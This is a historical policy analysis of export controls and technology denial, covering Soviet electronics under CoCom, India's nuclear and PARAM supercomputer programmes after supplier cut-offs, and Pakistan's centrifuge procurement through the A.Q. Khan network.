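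The historian Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* that copying condemned the Soviet chip industry to backwardness, because Western firms had moved on by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production line. The National Academies panel explained that chips are particularly hard to copy because an engineer cannot work out the manufacturing process by examining the finished device. Even American companies, with full access to the process and the equipment, needed a good deal of time to reproduce their own products in foreign subsidiaries. The panel thought that reliance on outdated Western technology might have preserved or even widened the Soviet lag, especially in computing.

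The Soviet chemical industry provides a test of this explanation, because the West did sell to it. Hanson studied chemical plants that imported Western equipment and found that the imports led to continued dependence. At one plant, managers made the British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands, three turns and the direction. An embargo can't explain this dependence, because the suppliers were providing both the equipment and the instructions.

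The argument is weaker for the armed forces, which had first claim on money, equipment and scientists. The 1987 panel found that many Soviet weapons in service were as modern as their Western equivalents. *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* (Lichenstein, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cited intelligence estimates that the Soviets fielded new technology in half the time the West took. Soviet designers also tended to avoid complicated systems that relied on advanced computers, as the CIA noted, so a lag in computing did not always mean a lag in weapons.

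The embargo was also part of the reason the Soviet Union absorbed foreign technology poorly. Smuggled machines usually come without training, spare parts or visits from the manufacturer's engineers. The Toshiba milling machines were an exception. Their suppliers kept updating and adjusting the software at the Soviet site until 1984, and the machines evidently worked. A country that cannot buy IBM's computers also has more reason to copy them.

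The evidence suggests that CoCom's controls delayed Soviet electronics manufacturing by perhaps a few years, and delayed Soviet access to the largest computers by longer. The delay was probably short or negligible where spies could steal the design or smugglers could bring in the few units needed. These estimates are rough because the Soviet economy's own defects would have caused much of the same lag without the controls.

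### What the controls cost the West

The 1987 panel commissioned an estimate of what the controls cost the United States from the economist William Finan. His *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* put the direct cost at $9.3 billion in 1985 and job losses at 188,000. The largest item was $5.9 billion in lost sales to other Western countries, compared with $1.4 billion in lost sales to the Soviet bloc and China. Paperwork, reduced research, refused licences and lost profits accounted for about $0.5 billion each.

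Western customers had switched to other suppliers to avoid delays and American rules on resale. Most of the damage came from controls on goods of low or medium military importance. These controls did the least for security, and foreign firms could often supply the same goods. Finan considered his total conservative because it left out long-term effects. The damage arose largely because American controls were stricter than those of other CoCom members. Finan reasoned that American firms would have suffered little competitive harm if every member had applied identical rules.

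Richard Perle, the assistant defense secretary in charge of export controls, dismissed the study as the work of "largely interested parties", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. He was defending his own policy. The panel did include executives from Hewlett-Packard and General Electric, which wanted to export, but a retired Air Force chief of staff led it, and its members included a former defense secretary and Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA. Inman had helped start the tightening in 1982 by releasing a CIA report on Soviet acquisitions.

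Lichenstein argued that industry had exaggerated its losses. In 1984 the government refused licences on security grounds for only $58.2 million of goods, less than 0.03% of American exports. This is a fair point about refusals, but most of the losses in Finan's estimate came from customers who went elsewhere without a licence being refused. Lichenstein also cited a Pentagon estimate that Soviet use of Western technology cost Western defence budgets $20–50 billion a year. The National Academies panel had found no support for that figure in the text of the Pentagon's report. Even if correct, the figure would measure the cost of the technology that had leaked, not the savings from what the controls had stopped.

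Finan's estimate has its own weakness as a measure of the national cost. The Congressional Research Service (2000) later warned that lost export sales alone are a poor guide to the economic burden of controls, because other effects, both good and bad, also matter. For instance, some of the people who would have made the lost exports may have found other work.

The panel wanted to keep the controls but narrow them. It had "little doubt" that the diversion of Western technology would have been considerably worse without the Defense Department's campaign in the early 1980s, but it feared that further tightening would do too much harm to trade and to the goodwill of allies.

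## India's nuclear programme after the 1974 cut-off

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974, a year before the Nuclear Suppliers Group held its first meeting. It had built much of its nuclear programme with foreign help and lost most of that help only after the test. Its case therefore shows how a cut-off affects a country that already has the basic technology. The effects on India's weapons and its power stations differed, so the delay to each needs a separate estimate.

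### A bomb made with imported help

In 1955 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS. Canada paid $9.5 million of the $17 million cost as foreign aid, according to *Exporting Disaster*, a critical history of Canadian reactor sales. The United States supplied the heavy water, a rare form of water that lets a reactor run on natural uranium. The reactor started up in July 1960, according to the Nuclear Museum, and produced most of the plutonium for India's 1974 test.

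India had promised both suppliers that it would use CIRUS for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The United States had itself set off underground nuclear explosions to release natural gas, so the idea was less strange then than it sounds now. But *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), an American diplomatic cable from the day of the test, records that Washington had warned India in 1970 that it would not accept explosives as a peaceful use. India disagreed with that reading of the agreement. The same cable cites a Canadian regulator's opinion from 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap. The suppliers had no common rule for dealing with this danger.

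India's 1974 test persuaded supplier states to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Hibbs (2013) writes in *Strengthening Legitimacy and Political Will for Nuclear Trade Controls* that the group's founders had no confidence that the NPT alone would stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Its 1978 guidelines went beyond the treaty by setting extra conditions on buyers, including a ban on explosive uses and limits on passing equipment to third countries. These guidelines came four years after India's first explosion, which foreign supply had probably brought forward.

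### Refusals and replacements

Canada ended its nuclear trade with India after the test. It had been helping to build two power reactors in Rajasthan. The first had opened in December 1973, but the second was unfinished. Indian engineers completed it themselves despite a shortage of heavy water, according to Frontline's *Nuclear questions*, and it opened in 1981. The loss of Canadian help also affected maintenance. In Business Standard's *Row Over N-Policy Stalls Repair Of Rajasthan Reactors*, the head of the company that had installed the reactors complained that politics was blocking repairs to tubes that specialists feared might rupture.

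The American cut-off mainly affected fuel. An American company had built India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur near Bombay, and it ran on imported enriched uranium. In 1978 Congress required countries to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection as a condition of American supply. *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* (Leventhal, 2005) traces this rule to the discovery that American heavy water had helped to make India's bomb. India refused the inspections and found other suppliers for Tarapur, first France, then China and, from 2001, Russia. Russia stopped in late 2004, in deference to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and agreed to resume in March 2006, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*.

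Heavy water was a more serious problem. The two reactors India was building near Madras each needed well over 200 tonnes to start, but India's plants produced less than 50 tonnes a year until 1984. The Soviet Union agreed in 1976 to supply heavy water for the Rajasthan reactors, on condition that inspectors could check how India used it. India wanted to keep the Madras reactors free of inspection, so it could not legally use Soviet water there.

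India started them anyway. Foreign Policy (1986) added up the country's known production, imports and losses and found that by 1985 it had 293 tonnes less uninspected heavy water than its reactors needed. Estimation errors could explain perhaps 60 tonnes of this. The article concluded that India had either diverted inspected water or secretly imported some, probably from China. Both governments denied it. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks arms exports, later reported that a German broker had smuggled at least 130 tonnes to India, which makes the secret-import explanation more convincing. The group also lists French and German help with India's heavy water plants. According to its *India Nuclear Milestones*, the West German firm Degussa re-exported 95 kilograms of American beryllium, a metal with uses in nuclear weapons, to India in 1984 and later paid an $800,000 fine.

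In *Ploughshares and Swords*, the historian Jayita Sarkar calls this practice of spreading purchases among many suppliers "hyperdiversification" and argues that it helped India get around the choke points of the non-proliferation system.

### The twenty-four years between tests

India did not test again until 11 and 13 May 1998. For much of those 24 years its leaders had not decided to build a usable weapon, so the whole gap should not be counted as delay. According to *India's Nuclear Proliferation Policy*, by the political scientist Gaurav Kampani, the prime minister did not formally authorise one until the spring of 1989. *Foreign Policy* estimated that by 1986 India had enough plutonium for five to ten bombs. India had pledged to use that plutonium peacefully, but it had given a similar pledge before 1974.

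George Perkovich's history *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) also emphasises politics. It recounts that Indira Gandhi approved new tests in the early 1980s and then changed her mind, and that a later government prepared to test in 1995 but held back after American satellites spotted the work. Neither government was held back by a lack of foreign supplies.

The years after 1989 are harder to explain. According to Kampani's *New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey*, India could not reliably deliver a nuclear weapon until 1994–95, and its leaders did not make the weapons ready for military use until 1999. Kampani attributes the delay to secrecy. Officials feared that foreign governments would press India to give up the programme, so they told very few people about it. During a crisis with Pakistan in 1990, the scientists had not yet shown the prototype to the air force that would have to drop it.

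Sarkar argues in South Asian Voices' *Article Review* that Kampani leaves out India's scarce resources and the limits that sanctions after 1974 placed on its technology. She adds that several of the countries he compares with India had foreign help with their weapons, whereas India is not known to have had any. These are reasonable objections to explaining the delay by secrecy alone. But she names no component that India was waiting for, while Kampani identifies decisions that leaders put off and people they kept uninformed.

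In Kampani's account, foreign pressure slowed the programme through fear of punishment. This is closer to the deterrence that Nicholas Miller studied than to a refusal to sell, so the supplier cartel contributed little to the delay, except that India's dependence on foreign fuel and equipment gave its leaders more to lose.

### How the embargo delayed one power station

The evidence on civil nuclear power is much better, because the Public Accounts Committee of India's parliament investigated why the two Madras reactors were so late. Its report, *Madras Atomic Power Project* (1989), shows that the first reactor was due to start up in December 1973 but did so in July 1983, about nine and a half years late. The second was about eight and a half years late.

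The first reactor was behind schedule before the embargo. By November 1973, six months before India's test, planners had postponed its start-up to June 1976. It started about seven years after that date, so if the revised schedule was realistic, the cut-off caused at most about seven years of delay.

The Department of Atomic Energy, which was building the station, told auditors in 1987 that the delays came mainly from the American and Canadian embargoes, the search for other suppliers, its policy of making equipment in India and its choice of a complex design. But in the breakdown it gave parliament, it attributed much less of the delay to the embargoes.

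| Cause of delay at the first Madras reactor | Share of total | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| End shields, large parts made in India | 30% | 3 years |
| Late supply of heavy water | 20% | 2 years |
| Instruments and design changes | 18% | 1 year 9 months |
| Building works | 10% | 1 year |
| Coolant tubes, made in India | 9% | 10 months |
| Standby coolers, caught by Canada's embargo | 8% | 9 months |
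| Final work before start-up | 5% | 6 months |

The coolers are the clearest case of denial. A French firm had forged steel plates for them and was about to send them to Canada for finishing when the embargo began. The plates went instead to India, where only two organisations had suitable machines, and the one that took the job was busy with its own orders. The finished coolers reached the site in July 1978, four years after the embargo began. They added only nine and a half months to the critical path, apparently because the Indian-made coolant tubes were not ready until September 1977. If the tubes had been ready on time, the same embargo would have caused a longer delay.

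India had planned four new heavy water plants for 1973–74 but opened them between 1978 and 1986, largely because of power cuts and trouble in scaling up the process. These were Indian failures, but they would have mattered less if India had been able to buy what it needed. The embargo delayed the first Madras reactor by a little under three years if the whole heavy water delay is attributed to it, and by about nine months if none of it is.

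Both figures may be too low, because India had been preparing for a refusal since the 1960s. The department's secretary told the committee that the early planners had insisted on Indian manufacture partly to save foreign currency, but mainly because they expected suppliers to cut India off eventually. Some of the years that Indian firms spent learning to make end shields therefore count as delay caused by denial, even though they came before the cut-off. The committee gave little weight to such arguments and blamed poor planning, inadequate surveys of the site and too much faith in manufacturers' promises.

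### Building times before and after

Other reactors took longer still. The dates below come from the Standing Committee on Energy's *Nuclear Power Generation* (2002), a later parliamentary inquiry, and from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. Each reactor's duration starts from either the beginning of construction or the government's approval of funds, depending on which date is available, so small differences between reactors mean little.

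| Reactor | Started | In commercial operation | Years | Built by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1 and 2 | 1964 | 1969 | 5 | American company |
| Rajasthan 1 | 1964 | 1973 | 9 | India with Canadian help |
| Rajasthan 2 | 1967 | 1981 | 14 | India, with Canadian help until 1974 |
| Madras 1 | 1967 | 1984 | 16 | India |
| Madras 2 | 1971 | 1986 | 15 | India |
| Narora 1 and 2 | 1974 | 1991 and 1992 | 17–18 | India |
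| Kakrapar 1 and 2 | 1981 | 1993 and 1995 | 12–14 | India |
| Tarapur 4 | 1998 | 2005 | 7 | India |
| Kudankulam 1 | 2002 | 2014 | 13 | India with Russian equipment |

The two Rajasthan reactors are the best comparison for estimating the embargo's effect, since they share a site and a design. The second took about five years longer to build. Canada's departure is an obvious reason, but late deliveries from Indian firms, which made 75 percent of its parts compared with 55 percent for the first, also delayed it. The embargo therefore probably added less than five years.

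By 2005 the cut-off's effect on building times had largely disappeared. Tarapur 4 was more than twice the size of the earlier Indian reactors, yet its builders finished it seven months ahead of schedule while India was still shut out of most nuclear trade. Kudankulam 1, built with Russian equipment under a 1988 agreement, took nearly twice as long, partly because of late documents, public protests and turbine repairs. Indian operators had also learned to run their reactors better, and average output rose from 60 percent of capacity in 1995 to 85 percent in 2001–02.

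### The target for 2000

In 1984 the department drew up a plan for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000. India had 2,720 megawatts at the end of 2000 and still had only 8,800 in April 2026, according to Punjab Kesari's *India targets over ten-fold expansion in nuclear power capacity* (2026).

The minister responsible blamed the shortfall on a lack of money, not on the embargo. In her written answer, the Lok Sabha's *Power Production* (1999), she said the department had sought 15,125 crore rupees (about 151 billion) for the five-year plan of the 1990s and the government had approved 4,261 crore. State auditors blamed slow execution, as Down To Earth's *CAG pulls up DAE* (1999) reported. Lack of money is not a full explanation, because the department spent less than its allocations from the early 1970s to the late 1980s. In 2002 the department told parliament that both foreign controls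 and a shortage of funds had slowed it down.

The department was also missing its targets long before the embargo. In 1954 it expected to have 8,000 megawatts by 1980–81. In 1968 it cut the target to 2,700 megawatts by 1978–79, but reached only 640. The India Forum (2019) describes unrealistic targets as one way India's atomic energy officials stay relevant to politicians. The gap between 10,000 and 2,720 megawatts is therefore a poor measure of how much the embargo set the programme back.

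### Lifting the embargo

The United States responded to the 1998 tests by cutting off most aid, arms sales and government credit, and by opposing international loans to India. Japan froze new aid. The United States began to ease its sanctions within months and waived most of the rest in September 2001. The sanctions probably had little effect on the reactor programme, because India had already gone without most nuclear imports for two decades.

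In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from its rule that buyers must put all their nuclear activities under inspection. India agreed to open more of its civilian reactors to inspectors, but kept its weapons and left other reactors closed to inspection. India has sought membership in the group since 2016 but had not obtained it by 2026. The group admits members by consensus, and China has objected to admitting a state outside the NPT.

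The exemption offers a rough test of how much denial had held India back. In 2007 Prime Minister Manmohan Singh suggested that international cooperation could double the 2020 target for nuclear capacity from 20,000 to 40,000 megawatts, but no such expansion followed. A liability law passed in 2010 discouraged foreign suppliers, so the test is imperfect, but India's own reactors also ran late. The first four reactors of its new 700-megawatt design were due to be supplying power by 2017, and the first of them started up in 2020.

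Opening the market helped more with fuel. In 2008 a uranium shortage was holding India's reactors to about 40 percent of their potential output. By 2017 the 14 inspected units were running at full capacity on imported uranium. Kaiga 4, which stayed outside inspection and so could not use imported fuel, came into service about 30 months late because of the shortage. But auditors blamed much of this on the department's mismanagement of its fuel supply, according to Frontline's *Fuel crisis*.

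### Estimates for weapons and power

Denial did not delay India's first explosion. It may have delayed a deliverable weapon by up to three years, but that figure is a judgement, because nobody has published a breakdown of the weapons programme like the one for Madras. If all the waiting before the 1989 decision was political, the delay was at most about six years, the time from that decision to 1994–95. The evidence that politics caused most of the 24-year gap between tests is fairly strong. Shortages of heavy water may have affected how many bombs India could make more than when it made the first.

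The cut-off probably delayed each civil power reactor that India was building in the 1970s and early 1980s by one to five years. The lower end is firmer, since it rests on an itemised account from a department that had an incentive to blame foreigners. By the early 2000s the delay in construction was close to zero, although the uranium shortage still reduced India's electricity output and held up at least one finished reactor.

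## India's PARAM supercomputer and the Cray refusal

India had trouble buying supercomputers, the fastest class of computer then made, for much the same reason that it had trouble buying heavy water. American officials feared that India would use them to design warheads and missiles. The United States did sell India a supercomputer made by Cray, the leading American make, though it was smaller than the one India had asked for. A deal for a second Cray collapsed in 1992, when India's own supercomputer, PARAM, was already running. This differs from the popular account, in which the United States refused to sell India a Cray and India built a better machine of its own.

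### What the United States refused

By early 1985, India was looking to buy a supercomputer, mainly to forecast the monsoon. Only the United States and Japan made them. According to *Designing the Third World Bomb* (Wisconsin Academy Review, 1990), the two had agreed in 1984 not to sell them to developing countries that rejected the NPT, so India faced a two-member supplier cartel. When its talks with Washington stalled, India showed interest in a Japanese model. In November 1986, the two suppliers agreed on rules for competing for the sale.

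The talks covered supervision as well as the computer's speed. American negotiators had wanted Americans to run the computer and make surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty. The negotiators had apparently dropped both demands by December 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. President Reagan approved a sale in a letter delivered on 25 March 1987, now at the National Security Archive (1987).

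India had asked for the Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors, but in October 1987 it settled for the single-processor X-MP/14 in a $20 million deal, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A minister told parliament that Washington did not consider the larger model "releasable" but that the processors in the two were identical, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987). India therefore got the technology it wanted, but less of it. The new national weather centre, NCMRWF, inaugurated the machine on 25 March 1989. The machine remained under American security supervision until 1994.

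The second request came from the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reported that Cray built an X-MP for the institute in about 1990, but the Bush administration spent two years arguing over how to keep it away from weapons work. The weather computer was fairly easy to supervise because it ran one program on one kind of data, and an audit would reveal any other use. The institute's computer would have been open to a whole faculty, some of whom studied rockets. *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993) reported that Washington proposed stationing Cray employees at the institute, but India refused.

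India gave up trying to buy a Cray X-MP in December 1992. The Bush administration had never decided whether to allow the sale, but the delay had the same effect as a refusal. By then the X-MP's technology was 11 years old, and Cray could not find another buyer.

| Buyer | Machine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weather service | Cray X-MP/24 | Refused in 1987 |
| Weather service | Cray X-MP/14 | Approved in 1987, running in 1989 |
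| Indian Institute of Science | Cray X-MP | Never approved; India withdrew in 1992 |
| Indian Institute of Science | IBM supercomputer | Licensed and installed in 1994 |

Later accounts often conflate these episodes. *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar, 2019) gives the version told at the agency that built PARAM, in which the United States denied India the weather computer. Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998) identifies the refused machine as a Y-MP, a different Cray model. The most careful explanation is in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* by Patnaik, who worked at the Bangalore institute. He attributes PARAM to "delays" in getting the weather Cray and to a belief that India could build its own. This fits the dates, since India decided on the project in 1987, the same year Washington approved the smaller Cray.

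### Many slow processors instead of one fast one

In August 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and gave it three years to build a machine that could run at 1,000 megaflops. A megaflop is a million arithmetic operations per second on numbers with decimal points. India's existing mainframes and smaller computers each ran at less than 10 megaflops.

Cray made each processor extremely fast, which took rare skills and expensive parts. C-DAC instead linked many cheap processors and divided each calculation among them, a method called parallel processing. It had a 64-processor prototype in barely two years and delivered the full 256-processor PARAM 8000 in the summer of 1991, on time and within budget.

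C-DAC took the prototype to a computing conference in Zurich in 1990. According to a popular but unverified story, it came second there, behind only an American machine. Patnaik describes the trip and says only that the machine was comparable to those developed in Europe.

The project took about 300 staff-years and had a budget of 375 million rupees. That was more than the price of the weather Cray, which had cost about 200 million rupees according to Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994). Auerbach reported that India had spent $10 million on PARAM, the same price as the second Cray, and Patnaik gives $12 million. Both figures appear to use exchange rates from the early to mid-1990s, after the rupee had lost more than half its 1988 value against the dollar. However, the PARAM budget also paid for a design that C-DAC could sell repeatedly and a staff that had grown to 200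 by the end of 1992.

### Peak speed and usable speed

A computer's peak speed is the speed it would reach if every processor were busy all the time. Each processor in the PARAM 8000 had a peak of 4.25 megaflops, so 256 of them had a combined peak of nearly 1,100 megaflops. In real applications the machine reached only 100 to 200 megaflops.

One reason is that part of almost any program has to run in sequence, and most of the processors are idle while it does. If a fraction s of the work cannot be divided, then N processors finish the job faster than one processor by a factor of

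speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If only 2 percent of a program's work cannot be divided among processors, 256 processors run it about 42 times as fast as one, which would give the PARAM 8000 roughly 180 megaflops. Processors also lose time exchanging data. But these may not have been the main losses. Patnaik reports that many programs ran proportionally faster as C-DAC added processors, which suggests that each processor was also running well below its own peak.

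The single-processor Cray had a peak speed of a little over 200 megaflops. PARAM 8000's theoretical peak was about five times that, but its usable speed was at best close to the Cray's peak. The Cray also ran below its peak in practice, but its users did not have to divide their programs among hundreds of processors.

C-DAC developed the PARAM 8600 in 1992 and 1993, replacing the original processors with faster ones. The claim that PARAM was "28 times" as powerful as the Cray refers to this later model. The figure matches the 8600's reported peak of 6,000 megaflops, so it compares only peak speeds. Auerbach's often-quoted PARAM price of $350,000 may not have been for a machine of that size.

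Running the same job on each machine gives a better comparison. Outlook India's *100,000,000,000 Barks And Bytes* reported how long three of them took to analyse a day's weather.

| Machine | Year | Peak speed in megaflops | Time for the weather job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X-MP/14 | 1989 | Just over 200 | 25 minutes |
| PARAM 8600 | 1992–93 | Up to 6,000 | 55 minutes |
| PARAM 10000 | 1998 | 100,000 | 3 minutes 40 seconds |

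The weather service's PARAM 8600 may have had fewer processors than the largest version, which would explain some of its slowness. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) quotes an engineer who had helped move the weather program to PARAM and had since joined Cray's parent company. He said the results were inexact and the performance unstable. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the required standard.

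### Chips below the control line

C-DAC designed the circuit boards and wrote more than a million lines of software, but it imported the processors. The PARAM 8000 used transputers, chips that the British company Inmos had designed to be linked together. The agreement between the United States and Japan restricted finished supercomputers, which it defined as machines capable of 100 megaflops or more. Transputers, which each had about a twentieth of that speed, remained on sale.

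The PARAM 8600 used an American chip, Intel's i860. Each chip had a peak of 60 megaflops, which was still under the export limit, and 16 of them did about as much useful work as 256 transputers. For the PARAM 10000, C-DAC used processors from another American company, Sun Microsystems, which shipped them in January 1998, a few weeks before the US government tightened its rules on computer exports.

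India had therefore replaced Cray's engineering with its own, but it still relied on foreign chips. Soviet designers faced a harder task because the supply of Western chips to them was also under embargo. PARAM is good evidence that a buyer can get round a limit on complete machines by combining weaker parts, and a country cut off from the best AI chips might try the same approach. However, it does not show that India could have coped if suppliers had withheld the parts too.

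American officials came to see this as a general problem. In 1995 a Stanford University study for the US government concluded that linking small computers was making large ones steadily harder to control. The government relied heavily on the study when it loosened its export rules the next year. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed that decision in *Export Controls* (1998) and objected that the study had no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. Agencies also gave the GAO no evidence that any country of concern had illegally boosted an American computer's performance after buying it.

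### A new competitor, or a worse computer

Cray's director of international trade said in 1993 that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American computer makers. That was true inside India, where C-DAC had sold 20 machines by October 1993, according to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993). It had sold only four abroad, two to a Russian institute and one each to universities in Canada and Germany. Auerbach also lists a British university among the buyers. Three years later the foreign total was still four. Cray had sold about 240 supercomputers by 1990, so PARAM hardly threatened it in world markets.

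Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project disagreed, saying the outcome vindicated American policy. He saw no reason to sell somebody an assault rifle "just because somebody can make a pistol." The weather results support him on the early PARAMs. The plans of India's main nuclear laboratory, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, also support him. It had built its own parallel computer, but in 1996 it was planning to buy a Cray as well. The head of its computer division explained that the laboratory's own machines would need modifying for some high-speed work.

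Milhollin's argument leaves out supervision. In 1992 the Times of India reported that staff at the weather centre had turned away engineers who wanted to use the Cray for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles, so the safeguards on that machine evidently worked. But nobody outside India supervised PARAM or the computers that Indian defence and nuclear laboratories built. American Energy Department officials who wanted to test a PARAM's performance could not get access to one. Safeguards might still have failed at a university with many users. Officials from American nuclear laboratories told GAO that a computer's use is easy to conceal.

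By the mid-1990s the United States had mostly abandoned the refusal. In 1994 it licensed an IBM supercomputer for the institute in Bangalore that had waited in vain for a Cray, as The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998) reported. On paper, the IBM machine was more than six times as fast as the Cray. From January 1996 American firms could sell quite powerful computers to civilian buyers in India without a licence, and they sent 19 in the next 21 months. Washington tightened the rules again in 1998, first by requiring exporters to report such sales in advance and then by imposing sanctions after India's nuclear tests.

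PARAM may have encouraged the loosening of export controls, but rapid progress in ordinary computers would probably have led to it anyway. PARAM also didn't end India's demand for foreign machines. The weather centre bought another Cray in 2001, and in 2019 India's three fastest computers were all Crays.

### The delay to forecasting

The weather service waited from early 1985 to October 1987 for permission to buy a Cray. It took another 17 months to get the machine running, but a buyer free to order at once would have needed time for that too. The delay was therefore at most about two and a half years, and probably less, because India spent part of that time holding out for a newer model and had not yet set up the centre that would use it. PARAM did not shorten the delay, because it arrived two years after the Cray.

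India did not have a working system for medium-range forecasts until June 1994, according to AIDMI, an Indian disaster-mitigation institute. Scientists spent the five years after the Cray arrived testing and adapting their methods. An earlier machine would have let them start sooner, but they would still have had to do that work.

Other countries' experience also suggests that the refusal was not the main obstacle. Europe's joint weather centre, one of the world's leading forecasters, had a two-processor X-MP by March 1984, five years before India, according to *ECMWF*, a history of its early computers. But South Korea, an American ally inside the NPT, could presumably have bought a supercomputer freely. It did not install its first one for weather forecasting until 1999, ten years after India, according to the Korea Meteorological Administration's chronology.

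The Bangalore institute lost more time, waiting about four years, from 1990 to 1994, for an American supercomputer. Researchers willing to rewrite their programs could have started using a PARAM in 1991, which would have cut their wait to about a year.

### The delay to weapons

The refusal did not delay a basic bomb, which India had tested in 1974 without a supercomputer. A US Energy Department study, summarised in GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), found that personal computers were adequate for simple designs and that, for advanced warheads, good test data mattered even more than the computer. India obtained new test data only in May 1998, when it already had the IBM machine and several PARAMs. The refusal therefore probably delayed its warheads very little, if at all.

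Missile and aircraft designers had more use for a fast computer, but engineers were turned away from the weather centre. A defence laboratory introduced its own parallel machine for aerodynamics in April 1993. If the designers could otherwise have had a Cray when the weather service did, they went without a fast computer for about four years. The effect on the missiles was probably much smaller, because India had designed its first intermediate-range missile without a Cray and launched it in 1989, two months after the weather centre inaugurated its Cray.

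## Pakistan's centrifuges and the A.Q. Khan network

Suppliers began to organise in 1974, just after India tested its first nuclear device. At the time, Pakistan had little more than a research reactor and a small power station at Karachi. Its president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had secretly decided in 1972 to seek a bomb, after Pakistan lost a war to India. He gave his scientists three years, according to NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Overview*, but they needed at least twelve.

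Pakistan tried both ways of getting the explosive material for a nuclear bomb. One is to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel in a reprocessing plant. The other is to enrich uranium, which Pakistan did with fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. For about two decades, suppliers kept Pakistan from making plutonium in quantity, but by then it had built its first bombs with uranium.

### From the 1972 decision to the 1998 tests

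Most of the dates below come from *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), a Norwegian defence study called *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), and declassified American documents in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010).

| Date | Pakistan's programme | Suppliers' response |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Bhutto decides to seek a bomb | |
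| 1973 | Talks begin on buying a French reprocessing plant | |
| 1974 | A.Q. Khan, working in the Netherlands, offers Bhutto his help | First trigger list |
| 1975 | Buying of centrifuge parts begins in August; Khan leaves with stolen designs in December | Nuclear Suppliers Group begins |
| 1978 | First uranium enriched on 4 April | France cancels the plant; Britain and the United States ask others to block sales |
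| 1979 | | United States cuts off aid in April |
| 1981 | | United States waives its sanctions |
| 1984 | Enrichment plant at Kahuta fully working | |
| 1990 | | United States suspends military aid |
| 1992 | | Nuclear Suppliers Group adopts a dual-use list |
| 1998 | Reactor for making plutonium announced in April; six nuclear tests on 28 and 30 May | |

The table has no date for the first bomb because the sources disagree. Khan later claimed that Pakistan could have assembled one in 1984, but in July of that year American intelligence thought Pakistan was at least two years from making enough material for a bomb. Laufer's chronology dates that step to the mid-1980s. Most scholars date Pakistan's covert arsenal to 1990, but this may reflect American law more than Pakistani engineering, because 1990 was the year the president could no longer certify to Congress that Pakistan had no bomb.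 The political scientist Christine Fair, in *Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, argues for a date perhaps as early as 1979, which is hard to reconcile with an enrichment plant that was not fully working until 1984. Pakistan most likely had its first usable bomb between 1984 and 1986, or slightly later.

### Buying a factory in pieces

Khan, a metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm in 1972. The firm was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. He had no clearance to visit the enrichment plant but went there repeatedly. Because he knew several languages, his employers had him translate secret design documents, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to them. When he left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, he took copied designs and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Breivik and Toft found no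 evidence that Pakistan had planted him at the firm.

Dutch intelligence had been watching Khan. According to Laufer, American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could monitor him for longer. Arresting him may have been the easiest way to slow the programme, and it would have required police rather than export controls.

The list of companies was nearly as useful as the designs, because Pakistan could make few of the parts itself. No government would have licensed the sale of a complete enrichment plant to Pakistan, so Pakistani agents bought components. Many of these were unfinished or had other uses, which kept them off the suppliers' trigger list. Two Dutch companies sold Pakistan 6,200 unfinished centrifuge parts. The Dutch government asked them not to, but no ban applied and the companies were unwilling to turn down such a large order.

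British officials discovered the problem in 1978 through orders for inverters, electrical equipment that centrifuges need but that also has ordinary industrial uses. They described it to other governments as a "potentially serious loophole" and banned further exports, but at least one shipment had already left. Pakistani engineers soon learned to copy the inverters.

That November, Britain and the United States asked other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to stop such sales, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2011). The American request was the first of about 300 over the next three years. Most governments promised to help, but Sweden worried about how it could control goods that were not on any list. A West German diplomat described his country's controls as more than adequate, although its firms had already sold Pakistan a good deal. The group did not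 list such goods until 1992, fourteen years after Britain pointed out the loophole.

American intelligence was also focused on the wrong route to a bomb. On 26 April 1978, three weeks after Khan's laboratory first enriched uranium, the CIA finished a study of Pakistan's prospects that considered only plutonium and judged even a crude device "probably many years away".

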